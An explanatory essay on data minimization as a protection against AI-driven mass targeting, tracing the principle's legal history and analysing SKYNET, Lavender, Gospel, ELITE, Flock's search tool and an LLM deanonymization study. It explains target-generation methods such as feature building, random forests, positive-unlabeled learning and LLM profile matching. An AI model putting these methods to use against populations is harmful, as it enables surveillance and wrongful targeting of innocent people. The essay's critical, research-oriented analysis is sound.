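# Data minimization as a defense against AI-enabled mass targeting

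## What is data minimization, and what is it meant to defend against?

Data minimization is the practice of collecting, keeping and sharing no more personal data than a stated purpose needs. It is a legal duty in the European Union, and the AI Now Institute, a US research group that favors tighter rules for technology companies, counts more than a hundred comparable data protection laws around the world. The usual argument for it is that organizations intrude less on people's lives and thieves who break into a database find less to take. A more ambitious argument has developed alongside AI. If software can search the records of a whole population and pick out individuals for arrest, deportation or attack, perhaps the best protection is not to create many of those records.

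### The legal definition

The standard wording comes from the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016). Article 5(1)(c) requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes of the processing. The ICO, the British data protection regulator, tells organisations to identify the minimum personal data they need to fulfil their purpose, and to hold that much and no more.

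The rule sets no ceiling on quantity. An enormous dataset can be lawful if the purpose needs all of it, and even a single item can be excessive if the purpose does not need it. This point is central to *Reconciling AI with the Data Minimization Principle* (2025), a paper from the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a think tank funded by a law firm and more than 85 companies. As an example of an excessive request, the paper cites a pharmaceutical company that wanted the records of every active patient at the medical centers in its prostate cancer study. The French regulator turned the company down because most of those patients did not have the disease.

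How much a data minimization rule restricts a company depends heavily on who defines the purpose of the collection. Most US state privacy laws with a minimization duty measure necessity against the purposes that a company discloses to its customers. Maryland measures it against the product or service that the customer requested. A weather app that discloses "advertising" as a purpose therefore has an argument for collecting location data under most of these laws, but a much weaker one in Maryland.

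### Where the principle came from

Data minimization took shape in the United States in the 1970s. In 1973 an advisory committee to the Department of Health, Education and Welfare published its founding document, *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*. The report set out five principles of "fair information practice", which prohibited secret record systems, gave people the right to see and correct their records, barred new uses without consent, and made organizations responsible for keeping data reliable and preventing its misuse. None of the principles set a general limit on collection, but the committee did want record keepers to remove data from computer files once it was no longer timely.

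The committee also feared that someone would use the Social Security number to build dossiers "from fragments of data in widely dispersed systems", a fear that now looks farsighted. It thought this was technically harder than most laymen realized, but still saw a strong case for discouraging linkage until the law offered better safeguards.

Congress supplied the missing limit in the Privacy Act of 1974, which allows a federal agency to keep only information about a person that is "relevant and necessary" to a purpose that a statute or executive order requires it to accomplish. The Privacy Protection Study Commission's *Personal Privacy in an Information Society* (1977) identified eight principles in the act, including one it named the Collection Limitation Principle.

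The principle became international with the OECD's *Guidelines on the Protection of Privacy and Transborder Flows of Personal Data* (1980), a non-binding text from an organization of mostly wealthy countries. Its first substantive principle is that "there should be limits to the collection of personal data". In an accompanying memorandum, the drafters hoped that lawmakers would end "indiscriminate collection" and listed collecting only the minimum necessary for the purpose as one possible limit. They added that holders might need to erase or anonymize data that no longer served a purpose, because people stop guarding data that no longer interests them. European law first required that data be "not excessive" and then, in the GDPR, that it be "limited to what is necessary". *Fair Information Practices* (Gellman, 2025) traces many national privacy laws to this family of principles, on which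 countries have converged since the late 1970s.

### One bus app, five kinds of limit

AI Now uses "data minimization" to cover limits on data collection, use and retention. The distinctions matter here because these limits fail in different circumstances. Imagine a city transit app that shows the next departures and sells tickets.

Minimization means collecting only the data those two jobs need. The app needs the stop a passenger is asking about and a payment. It doesn't need the phone's location every few minutes, the passenger's contacts, or the advertising ID, a resettable code that lets apps and advertisers recognize the same phone. If the developers leave these out, the app doesn't create a trail of the passenger's movements.

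Purpose limitation, in Article 5(1)(b), governs how the operator uses the data it holds. The operator keeps ticket records to handle refunds and may not use them for an incompatible purpose, such as working out which passengers travel to a particular mosque. The records still exist, and the protection is a rule about how they are used.

Minimization covers keeping data as well as collecting it, so a limit on how long the operator keeps the same records is also a form of minimization. Article 5(1)(e) of the GDPR, labeled "storage limitation", allows data to be kept in identifiable form for no longer than the purpose requires. If the operator deletes each journey after thirty days, anyone who later gets into the database, by warrant or by theft, finds one month of travel instead of ten years.

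An operator anonymizes data by changing it until it no longer relates to an identifiable person, for example by storing only how many people boarded at each stop in each hour. Deleting the names alone is much weaker. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which the EU's joint board of privacy regulators put out for consultation in July, a person is identifiable if someone could realistically distinguish them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently. That test fits targeting well, since police can wait for someone at the right bus stop without knowing their name. The board also holds that the same data can be anonymous for one holder and personal for another. A university researcher may be unable to tell who made a set of nameless journeys, while an agency with cameras at the stops can match them to faces. Finding out who a nameless record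 belongs to is called re-identification.

Dispersal means leaving personal data with many separate holders, or on people's own devices, instead of in one store. A passenger's journey history could stay on their phone, or each city could run its own ticket system with no national database. The total amount of data does not have to fall.

### Mass targeting

An ordinary investigation starts with a suspect, and detectives then gather records about that person, tap their phone or follow their car. Mass targeting starts with records about everyone. Its central step is target generation, the use of software to produce a list of people or places for arrest, attack or other action. This does not require anyone on the list to have been under suspicion beforehand.

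The 1977 commission pointed out that a programmer could have a computer search by characteristics instead of by name, for example to list every blonde, female executive director of a federal commission. The Privacy Act covered only records that an agency retrieved by name or another identifier, so such a search could fall outside the law.

Making sense of the results has since become easier. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in February 2026 that AI can turn "scattered, individually innocuous data" into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life, automatically and at massive scale. The Spokesman-Review quoted the statement in its coverage of his refusal to let the company's tools serve mass domestic surveillance. Amodei was arguing one side of a dispute with the Pentagon, but his description is close to what the HEW committee feared in 1973, except that the technical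 difficulty is gone.

Data minimization does little to protect a single suspect, because investigators can always create new data by watching that person. They cannot follow forty million people, so to search a whole population they depend largely on existing records, such as those created to sell bus tickets or show adverts. Minimization can shrink these records by reducing coverage, the share of the population in the data, or depth, how much the data reveals about each person.

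Between the bus ticket and the arrest lie five links:

1. **Collection.** Someone records the data. The transit app logs a journey.
2. **Acquisition.** The targeter gets hold of it, by asking another agency, serving an order, stealing it, or buying it from a data broker, a company that buys or gathers personal data and sells it to others.
3. **Linkage.** Software decides that the traveler, a visa file and a phone account belong to the same person. Statisticians call this record linkage.
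4. **Inference.** The software derives something that no single record contains, such as a person's religion or their pattern of life: home, work, contacts and usual journeys.
5. **Action.** Officials or soldiers arrest, deport or attack the person, or a company turns them away.

Minimization acts at collection, and again at acquisition when it stops a holder from passing data on. Retention limits also act at acquisition, because they determine how much data is left for the targeter to obtain. Dispersal slows acquisition because the targeter must approach more holders, and it makes linkage harder because there are more formats and identifiers to reconcile. Anonymization works mainly against linkage, but the EDPB's tests cover more than that. Data safely passes them only if nobody can isolate one person's record, link it to other data about that person, or infer facts about them. Purpose limitation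 can apply at every step after collection, by banning disclosure of the ticket records, analysis of them for a new purpose, or action based on the result.

A limit early in the chain therefore needs the cooperation of the bus company, while a late one needs the cooperation of the agency that wants the list. But someone has to choose early limits before anyone knows which data will turn out to be dangerous, and those limits take the data away from transport planners and medical researchers as well as from the police.

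### Four adversaries

Whether a data limit works depends on whom it is meant to stop, particularly on whether it relies on that party's compliance and whether that party can get the same facts elsewhere.

A firm may run the whole chain itself, for instance to decide which applicants to reject, and it may also supply data to everyone else. Data protection law applies to firms at every link, and minimization rules can work as intended here. Sweden's regulator, for example, stopped the use of facial recognition to take attendance in schools because it was out of proportion to the goal. The weakness is again in how the purpose is defined. AI Now asks whether maximizing advertising revenue counts as a reasonable business purpose and, if so, whether it would justify almost limitless collection. Regulators have enforced the rules unevenly for years and have not settled the question.

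Purpose limits constrain a government that obeys its own laws, but such a government will still use whatever the law leaves open. In the United States that includes commercially available information, the government's term for data that anyone, including an agency, can buy. Axios reported Amodei as saying that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Greg Nojeim of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told Gizmodo that the Defense Department is buying such information and that this is "all technically legal right now". The Pentagon's position is that law and policy already prohibit mass surveillance of Americans. Just Security, a law and national security journal, replied that this reassurance quietly excludes purchased data from the meaning of "surveillance", including metadata, the record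 of who contacted whom, when and from where.

The government's own duty to minimize data is looser than it sounds. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Overview of the Privacy Act of 1974*, an agency complies so long as the information it keeps is relevant and necessary to a legal purpose of the agency, so a broader purpose lets it justify keeping more. One court accepted as "relevant and necessary" a record of an unsubstantiated allegation that a federal agent had committed a crime. Agencies can also exempt their own record systems from much of the act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Gutting the Privacy Act* (2021) describes how the Department of Homeland Security used its public notices about record systems to exempt them from all the act's requirements except the restrictions on dissemination, then avoided those restrictions through broad "routine use" clauses. The health department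 claimed far fewer exemptions. Where agencies can exempt themselves this way, minimization by private firms may protect people more than minimization by the state, because an agency cannot buy a location trail that no app recorded.

Purpose limits are weakest against a government that changes its law or ignores it. The OECD's rule on use has always had an exception for disclosure "by the authority of law", so a new statute can open any database to the government. The Privacy Act has a similar weakness. An executive order can define an agency's purpose, so a new order can change what counts as necessary without anyone breaking the act. Dispersing data among many holders also protects less when one government has authority over all of them, since it can order each to hand over its share. Deletion protects past records better, because no decree can restore journey data that the operator has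 already erased. The government can still order the operator to start recording passengers' names.

A foreign army operates outside the legal system of the people it targets. Promises made to Americans about American data do not protect people in other countries, which is why Kristina Irion, an information law scholar at the University of Amsterdam, called in 2026 for multilateral guardrails against AI-powered mass surveillance. An army can buy data, hack into the systems that hold it, or capture the servers when it takes a town. If local firms and ministries minimize the data they hold, all three methods yield less. Minimization does not limit what the army collects from its own drones and intercepted calls, so its value depends on how much of the target list comes from civilian records.

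### The claim and the objection

The argument for data minimization is that target generation depends on records about people who are not yet under suspicion. If less data is collected, and it is deleted sooner and shared with fewer holders, a targeter can list fewer people and has less information to judge them by. This protection should survive a change of government or a broken promise better than rules on how data may be used, because it relies on the data being absent.

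The objection is that a targeter needs only a few facts about each person, and AI can assemble them from ordinary records that no realistic law would abolish. A targeter that lacks some of this data can collect it, or use a less accurate list that includes more innocent people.

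## How does software turn personal records into a list of targets?

The usual method has six steps. A targeter gathers records on a large population, and software turns each person's records into a set of numbers, known as features. The software learns from a few known targets which features set them apart, then scores everyone else by how closely they match. Somebody chooses a cut-off, and officers or soldiers go and find the people above it. Each step needs something different:

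| Step | What it needs | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Gather records | Breadth: records on most of the population | People missing from the data never get a score |
| Build features | Detail about each person | Targets and ordinary people look the same |
| Learn from known targets | Labeled examples: people the targeter already knows to be targets | The software has no pattern to learn, so an analyst must write one by hand |
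| Score everyone | The same features for every person | Scores for people with patchy records are unreliable |
| Set a cut-off | A trustworthy estimate of the error rates | Nobody knows how many innocent people are on the list |
| Locate the people above it | Fresh location | The targeter has a list but cannot reach the people on it |

Phone companies, app makers and ministries can minimize their data to reduce its breadth and detail and the amount of recent location information it contains. They have much less influence over the labeled examples, which usually come from the targeter's own files.

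### SKYNET and Pakistan's phone records

The best-documented case is SKYNET, a program in which the US National Security Agency (NSA) searched Pakistani phone records for couriers serving al-Qaeda's leaders. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked the agency's 2012 slides, and The Intercept published them in 2015. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), a presentation from June 2012, describes how the team built and tested its courier model. The Intercept's second *SKYNET* presentation (2015) covers where the records came from and what analysts did with the results.

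The NSA was acquiring bulk call metadata, including cell tower logs, from Pakistan's major phone companies, though it is unclear from the slides how. The team scored about 55 million "selectors", the agency's word for identifiers such as a phone number or SIM card. The number of people may differ, since one person can own several SIMs and a family can share one. The team left out phones that had traveled beyond Afghanistan and Pakistan. It looked for strangers who used their phones the way known couriers did, rather than tracing the couriers' contacts, which is the traditional way to extend an investigation.

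The team computed about 80 features for each phone from the logs. One was the number of different towers the phone connected to, because couriers travel more than most Pakistanis. Another was the average number of incoming calls a day. Analysts in the wider program also looked for pairs of phones that traveled together, and for phones that only received calls, were often turned off or changed SIM cards unusually often.

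None of this requires the content of calls, but much of it requires a long, detailed record. For example, analysts wanted to know who traveled to or from Peshawar every other Sunday. A phone company that deleted its tower logs after a week could not have answered that. But an agency that copied the logs every day could have built up the history itself, so a retention limit helps only if the targeter lacks continuous access.

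### Seven couriers and a random forest

Labeled examples were scarce. The team had seven known couriers, or more exactly seven pairs of a phone number and a SIM identity.

Its initial detector averaged the couriers' features into one typical courier and measured how far every other phone was from that average. This worked badly. With a cut-off loose enough to catch half the couriers, the detector also flagged 20% of ordinary phones, or 43% when the team used only the features labeled "outgoing" (presumably those based on calls and messages made from the phone). Random guessing would have flagged 50%.

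The team then tried a random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no tests on the features. A tree might check whether a phone used more than sixty towers last month and then, among the phones that did, whether it made fewer than two calls a day. The software picks the tests that best separate the known couriers from ordinary phones. A single tree tends to fit the quirks of its examples, so the software grows many trees, each from a random sample of the phones and with a random choice of features at every test. A phone's score is the share of trees that classify it as a courier's. Unlike an average, a forest can pick up combinations of features, such as traveling a lot and making few calls, which is less common than either habit alone.

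To test the forest, the team trained it on six of the seven couriers and a random sample of ordinary phones, then checked whether it could find the seventh. It repeated this with each courier held out in turn. The sample had 100,000 phones, and the team assumed that none belonged to couriers. On one slide, the team reported very low false-alarm rates "if we're allowed to miss half of them", meaning half the couriers. At that setting, the false-alarm rate, or the share of ordinary phones wrongly flagged, was 0.18%.

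The team wanted more examples, so it searched the NSA's own intelligence reports for the word "courier", took the mobile numbers it found and kept those with "interesting" travel patterns. With these in the training data, the false-alarm rate fell to 0.008%.

It also ran the forest over all 55 million phones and counted how many of the top scorers the NSA was already monitoring.

| Method | False-alarm rate at a 50% miss rate | Already monitored, top 500 | Already monitored, top 100 |
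|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Distance from the average courier, all features | 20% | not given | not given |
| Distance from the average courier, outgoing features | 43% | not given | not given |
| Random forest, seven couriers | 0.18% | 5 | 1 |
| Random forest, more examples | 0.008% | 21 | 6 |

Both random forest results come from the outgoing features alone, although press accounts usually attribute them to all 80 features. If that is right, the best model needed less detail about each phone than the NSA had.

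### What a low false-alarm rate means among 55 million phones

A rate of 0.18% across 55 million phones is 99,000 false alarms. A rate of 0.008% is 4,400. Whether that makes a usable list depends on how many real couriers there are. Nobody outside the NSA knows, so suppose there were 2,000, and the forest found half of them, as in the test. Precision, the share of flagged phones that really are couriers', is then:

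precision = couriers flagged ÷ (couriers flagged + ordinary phones flagged)

- At 0.18%: 1,000 ÷ (1,000 + 99,000) = 1%
- At 0.008%: 1,000 ÷ (1,000 + 4,400) = 18.5%

Even in the better case, more than four out of five phones on the list belong to someone who is not a courier, although the software correctly cleared 99.992% of ordinary phones. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. When the people sought are very rare, even a tiny error rate among everyone else can produce more false matches than true ones. With 200 couriers instead of 2,000, only about 2% of the listed phones would belong to couriers, even at the lower false-alarm rate. With 2,000 couriers, that rate would have to fall to about 0.0018%, less than a quarter of the team's best result, for half the listed phones to be couriers'.

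This also gives the targeter a reason to search fewer people. Every extra million phones adds 80 false alarms at the lower rate and 1,800 at the higher one, whether or not any of them belongs to a courier. A targeter who can first rule out most of the population, for example by looking only at people who travel between two cities, gets a shorter and probably better list.

Another option is to raise the cut-off and look only at the highest scores. The best available check on this is how many of those phones were already being monitored. Six of the top 100 were, which is 46 times the number expected by chance and suggests that the forest had found a real pattern. But the NSA monitored phones for many reasons besides courier work, and some of the six could have been phones from the intelligence reports that the team had just used for training. The other 94 may have been undiscovered couriers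 or people with unusual jobs.

### Problems with the test

Patrick Ball, director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, thought the NSA's figures were far too optimistic. In Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?*, he called the work "bad science", mainly because there were so few known terrorists to train and test the model on. He added that if the NSA had used the same records for both, its assessment of the model was worthless.

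The slides only partly show whether the team tested the forest on phones it had not trained on. The team held back each courier in turn, but it is unclear whether it also held back ordinary phones. A random forest comes close to memorizing its training examples. If the same 100,000 phones were used for both training and testing, the forest had already been trained to classify them as innocent, and its false-alarm rate on the rest of Pakistan would have been higher than in the test.

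Even with a clean separation, the percentages rest on very few phones. Half of seven couriers is three or four phones, so one phone's score could shift the cut-off. Eight phones make up 0.008% of 100,000, and another random sample could easily have produced five or twelve. On the same assumptions, that would put precision anywhere from about 13% to 27%. The extra examples also made the forest slightly worse at ranking the couriers near the top, which was another of the team's measures.

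Ball was more diplomatic with SC Magazine, saying that random forests are a good algorithm but that the training data was insufficient and unrepresentative and the validation inadequate. More phones in the sample would not fix unrepresentative data. The seven couriers all served the same leadership and may have worked similar routes, so the test measures how well the forest finds a courier who resembles the other six. Couriers with different habits could score low without anyone noticing. The team chose the examples from the intelligence reports partly for their travel, so the forest may have learned what analysts find interesting instead of what couriers do.

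*Cross-validation is insufficient for model validation* (2019), a paper from Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, argues that cross-validation, which means holding back some data to test on as the SKYNET team did, is not enough to validate a model. It recommends that modelers also check the quality of the data, acknowledge the role of their own judgment and open the model to wider peer review, which is difficult for a secret program.

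The team assumed that none of the 100,000 randomly sampled phones belonged to couriers, which probably made the forest look worse than it was. If Pakistan had 2,000 couriers, the sample would include about four of their phones, and the team would have counted as a false alarm any that the forest flagged. It counted only eight false alarms, so removing even one or two real couriers would noticeably lower the total.

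Among the phones that had been to both Peshawar and Lahore, the one with the highest score probably belonged, the NSA thought, to Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, an Al Jazeera journalist. The slide describes him as a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood and as an Al Jazeera employee. Zaidan says he has no association with al-Qaeda. He interviewed Osama bin Laden before the September 11 attacks, and his job involved traveling to places where militants operate and talking to people who knew them, which leaves much the same trail as a courier's work. A more detailed log of his movements would not have cleared him, because he differs from a courier in why he travels, which tower records don't show.

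### Did the scores lead to strikes?

In 2016 Christian Grothoff and J.M. Porup argued in the technology magazine Ars Technica that the NSA's SKYNET might be killing thousands of innocent people. According to Privacy International's summary, *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people*, US drones had killed between 2,500 and 4,000 people since 2004. The government had classified most of them as extremists, but given the flaws in the model, they may have been innocent.

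No published evidence shows that a SKYNET score led directly to a strike. The slides place a "human in the loop" after the software, an analyst who reads and evaluates the travel reports and sets priorities. Jim Treinen, a security researcher at the company ProtectWise, told SC Magazine that the algorithm was more likely to be advisory, with human analysts making the final decisions, "or at least I would hope so". The government also appears not to have treated every flagged phone as a target, since the list of 99,000 is many times larger than the number of people drones killed. This argument is weaker for the later model, whose 4,400 false alarms are close to the upper estimate of deaths.

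Zaidan sued, claiming that being on the SKYNET list had put him on the US government's "Kill List". In *Zaidan v. Trump*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed his claim in June 2018. The judge accepted for the purposes of the case that he was on the SKYNET list, but called the link to the Kill List "mere speculation" because he had not alleged that the United States had struck even one person on the SKYNET list. The judge let a second journalist, Bilal Abdul Kareem, continue his case based on five near misses from aerial attacks in Syria.

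The ruling decided whether Zaidan had alleged enough to sue, so it leaves open what the NSA did with the scores. His complaint also said that President Obama's 2013 guidance on strikes covered designating people from metadata alone, without knowing who they were. If so, the government had at least planned for such decisions.

### Finding the people on the list

SKYNET's analysts used the same phone data to locate people. They worked out where a suspected courier regularly met others, then pulled the records of every phone at that place during the meeting. This requires current data, because last year's tower records are little help in finding someone who has moved.

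US immigration enforcement depends even more on this last step. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) often knows whom it wants to deport, without needing a model to guess from their behavior, but lacks a current address. *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, an entry in the Department of Homeland Security's 2025 AI inventory, describes a tool that uses generative AI to extract addresses from messy documents such as rap sheets and warrants. The government technology news site FedScoop reports that the tool, known as ELITE, runs on technology from the data analysis company Palantir. According to 404 Media's *ELITE*, the tool also takes in addresses from the Department of Health and Human Services, and ICE uses it to find places where many people it might detain could be living.

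Withholding behavioral detail would do little to prevent a list like this, but withholding the health department's addresses could do more, unless ICE can get equally recent ones elsewhere.

### What language models add

SKYNET started from call logs, which were already in tables. Most of what people write and say is not, and until recently a person had to read it. Language models can now extract features from transcripts, tips and online posts too. DHS's *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing* describes a language model that ICE already uses to add a short summary to each tip from its web form, so that staff can pick out the urgent ones faster.

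*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for matching people's posts on Hacker News, a technology forum, to their LinkedIn profiles across a large population. A language model extracts identifying details from the posts, such as a person's job and interests. Software converts these details into numbers that represent their meaning, and a search that takes little computing power finds the profiles with the most similar numbers. A stronger model then reads this shortlist and picks the most likely match. Finally, a model rates its confidence in the match, so the researchers can discard matches that fall below a chosen cut-off.

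With the cut-off at 99% precision, the pipeline found 45.1% of the matches, while an older method that depends on structured data found 0.1%. Without the close reading of the shortlist, the pipeline found only 4.4%. The design also saves money, because a cheap search discards most candidates before the close reading. In a separate experiment, the researchers let an AI agent search the web for each person's identity, at $1 to $4 per profile. At that price, investigating as many people as there were phones in SKYNET's data would cost $55 million to $220 million.

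Lermen and colleagues' main experiments did not face the base-rate problem because everyone in them had a match to find. They point out that when few people have a match, most of the software's guesses will be wrong. Their test profiles also came from people who had openly linked their accounts before the researchers removed the links. These people were probably easier to identify than someone trying to hide.

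Language models also reduce the need for labeled examples, because the user can describe the person sought in ordinary words. Flock Safety, a US company that runs a large network of license plate cameras for police, has built such a tool, OS Investigate. *Flock's new AI tool lets police search people by movement* (Constantin, 2026) describes what WIRED reporters learned from files exposed through the company's login pages. Fourteen of the tool's prompts need no plate, name or physical description. The officer gives a place, a period and a behavior, and the tool returns the vehicles or people that fit. It can then attach names, addresses, relatives and phone numbers to a plate. One prompt flags vehicles that visited three or more shops in three days, which might catch a shoplifting gang but would also flag many ordinary shoppers.

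The tool is still in testing with what Gizmodo calls a small group of agencies, and the reporters could not see what checks Flock applies on its own servers. Searching for suspicious patterns is an older idea. SKYNET's analysts wrote their own searches, such as one for people who went to Peshawar every other Sunday, and Flock already advertised a "Convoy Search" for vehicles that often appear together. The ACLU, a US civil liberties group, objects that such features use the cameras "to generate suspicion" instead of following it up. With a language model, an officer can run these searches without an engineer or a set of known offenders. But without known offenders, the officer loses the only means the SKYNET team had of estimating its error rate, which was to count how many known couriers it missed.

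In the West Bank, the Israeli army uses language models to choose people for arrest, according to +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*. Intelligence sources told the magazine that small models search intercepted communications for Palestinians who express anger at the occupation or use words that suggest "troublemaking", and that the army has used models to predict who might throw stones at soldiers. Commanders can read the material in Hebrew translation and pick suspects themselves. At the time of the report, the army was also training a much larger model to answer questions about named individuals, using about 100 billion words of Arabic, partly from intercepted conversations.

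Anger at the occupation is common, so searching for it, unlike searching for couriers, produces a long list with few misreadings. But anger is weak evidence that someone intends to attack. That may not matter to the people using the list. The sources said that a vague suspicion is often enough to put a Palestinian in administrative detention, a renewable six-month term without charge or trial, and that some commanders just want a certain number of arrests each month. A list with a precision of 18.5% might suit those commanders, because a mistaken arrest has few consequences for them. The army did not answer the magazine's detailed questions, but said that professionals lead a rigorous process for using any such tool to ensure that the intelligence is as accurate as possible.

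## What data did the known targeting systems use?

Governments collected most of the data themselves. The Israeli army intercepted phone traffic in Gaza, police in Xinjiang stopped people at checkpoints, US immigration officers drew on health department files, and the US military used its own satellites and drones over Iran. Companies supplied software, storage and some records, but little of what outsiders know about these systems involves purchased personal data. Much of that knowledge comes from leaks and anonymous officers, and some of the operators dispute it.

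### Lavender

In earlier wars in Gaza, the Israeli army bombed only senior militants in their homes. An officer first had to confirm the person's rank, find out where he lived and know when he was home, which was manageable for a few dozen people. After Hamas-led militants killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel on October 7, 2023, the army extended the policy to all of the tens of thousands of members of Hamas's military wing. It did not know who most of the junior members were because it had not routinely tracked them.

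For *'Lavender'*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, Abraham (2024) interviewed six intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets during the war in Gaza. They said the Israeli army's Lavender software analyzed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave almost every one of them a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak, it marked 37,000 people as potential targets.

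The fullest description of the data comes from a 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, then head of Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit. Sariel recommended feeding a "target machine" with photos, phone data, contacts, social media connections and battlefield information. His examples of incriminating features included sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving often. He did not name Lavender, and Human Rights Watch, which analyzed four of the army's digital tools, cautions that outsiders cannot know which features Lavender uses. If it uses phone changes and frequent moves, those features would have become much less informative during the war, which displaced about 1.7 million people within weeks.

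Human Rights Watch also studied a 2023 lecture by Unit 8200's head of data science and AI. He described positive unlabeled learning, a method for finding people who resemble known militants, much as the NSA's SKYNET team searched for couriers. The rest of the population is "unlabeled" because nobody has established who else is a militant. The method depends heavily on an accurate list of known militants. One of Abraham's sources, who worked with the team that trained Lavender, said the team's list included civil defense workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, so the software may have learned to treat a public employee's calling habits as a militant's.

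About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred marked people by hand and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt the list without examining the evidence on each person. If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 marked people were wrongly included.

That is roughly 0.16% of the Gazans who were not militants, almost the same false-alarm rate as SKYNET's first random forest. At that rate, almost every phone on SKYNET's list would probably have belonged to an innocent person, but Lavender's list was 90% correct because militants made up more than 1% of Gaza's population. Software with the same false-alarm rate is therefore far more usable against a large armed group in a small territory than against a few couriers in a large country.

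The 90% figure also applies only to the cut-off in use when staff took the sample. A senior officer told Abraham that the army used a lower cut-off on days when too few people scored high enough to attack, and that a broader definition of "operative" brought in police officers and civil defense workers. The check tested for affiliation with Hamas, which also governed Gaza, so the share who were fighters may have been lower still.

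Many of the mistakes came from linking records to the wrong person. The software marked people who shared a name and nickname with a militant, and people who used a phone that had once belonged to one. The senior officer said the most common error occurred when the target had given his phone to his son, his brother or another man. Apart from an estimate of civilian deaths, the only check before bombing a suspected junior militant's house was to confirm that the target was male. The officer said this took about 20 seconds and sometimes meant listening to a voice. This check could not reveal that a phone had passed between men.

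The army denies most of this. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) describes Lavender as a general-purpose database that cross-references existing intelligence, and states that a person's inclusion is never enough to make them a target. It says an analyst must assess the person independently, an intelligence officer must approve the result, and a commander decides whether to strike. In a reply to The Guardian, the IDF also denied using any AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict who is one.

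That last denial is hard to reconcile with the 2023 lecture, in which the speaker said his system found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants and had identified Hamas missile squad commanders in 2021. The two sides' accounts of human checking could both be accurate if commanders waived the written rules in practice. An analyst at the British defense think tank RUSI concluded in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that nobody can fully judge the reported claims without access to the systems. The evidence is strongest on the kinds of data used, because the army's own list of intelligence sources includes intercepted communications, aerial images, informants, captured documents and open-source information. It is weaker for the 37,000 and 90% figures, which come from anonymous officers.

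### Where's Daddy, the Gospel and the evacuation map

The army also needed location data to attack the people on Lavender's list. Abraham's sources said that surveillance systems linked each resident to a family home, and that software called Where's Daddy? tracked thousands of marked people and alerted an officer when one went home. One source said he added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

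Human Rights Watch confirmed that the army uses a tool with this function and that it relies on phone location, but could not confirm other technical details. It considers phone location too imprecise for such strikes, and a phone may not be with its owner. No error rate is public, but Abraham's sources described bombings of houses where the target was absent, which officers did not know because they had not checked in real time.

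The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, suggests buildings rather than people as targets. The IDF says it merges separate datasets and shows analysts places that may have a military connection. According to The Jerusalem Post, its inputs include intercepted communications and satellite footage. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, compares it to a recommendation engine. If satellite images, phone data and informants' reports repeatedly link a man to the same place, the software suggests that place, which in Gaza would probably be his family's home.

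Seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence told +972 Magazine, for its November 2023 article *‘A mass assassination factory’*, that the army had files on most potential targets in Gaza, including homes, with an estimate of how many civilians an attack would kill. They also described "power targets", such as apartment towers and banks, which they said the army struck mainly to put pressure on Palestinian society. By the army's own figures, 1,329 of the first 2,687 targets were power targets. A former official said that every building in Gaza had some connection to Hamas, so anyone who wanted to turn a tower into a target could. If that is right, removing a few records would have protected very few buildings. The army told The Washington Post that the tools have reduced collateral damage and made a human-led process more accurate.

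Another tool monitored where civilians were. It divided Gaza into 620 blocks and used location data, reportedly from more than a million phones, to estimate what share of each block's population had left after the army ordered people to leave the north. Officers told journalists that they used this information when choosing actions and weapons. Human Rights Watch later found what appears to be related data in the source code of an army website, including population figures that matched a ten-year-old census and the surnames of the largest families in each block. Human Rights Watch could not confirm how the army used that data.

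Missing data endangers civilians in this system. Israel had cut off electricity to Gaza, and a family whose phones have run out of power looks the same on the map as a family that has left.

### The archive of phone calls

Israel's Unit 8200 once had room on its own servers for the calls of tens of thousands of Palestinians it considered suspects. *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, a 2025 investigation by +972 Magazine, Local Call and The Guardian, reports that the unit now stores the calls of millions of people in Gaza and the West Bank on Microsoft's Azure cloud platform. Yossi Sariel, then the unit's commander, secured the support of Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in 2021. One officer who served under Sariel described his aim as "tracking everyone, all the time".

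Unit 8200 intercepted the calls itself rather than getting the recordings from Microsoft. Ara, a Catalan newspaper, attributes this ability to Israel's control over Palestinian telecommunications infrastructure. The leaked documents suggest that the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft's Dutch servers by July 2025, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, but they don't show how much of it belonged to Unit 8200. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Cloud Used by Israel's Unit 8200 for Palestinian Surveillance* reported that operators usually keep the audio for about a month, or longer if they need it.

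Limited storage had accidentally worked like data minimization, because the unit had to choose whose calls to keep and chose people already under suspicion. Once storage was no longer a constraint, the unit could search the past calls of people nobody had suspected when they made them. Three intelligence sources said the archive had helped plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza. Another officer said that when the army wants to arrest someone in the West Bank without a good enough reason, it finds "the excuse" in the archive. Several sources also credited the archive with preventing attacks on Israelis. None gave an error rate, which would be hard to define when officers search the archive for a pretext.

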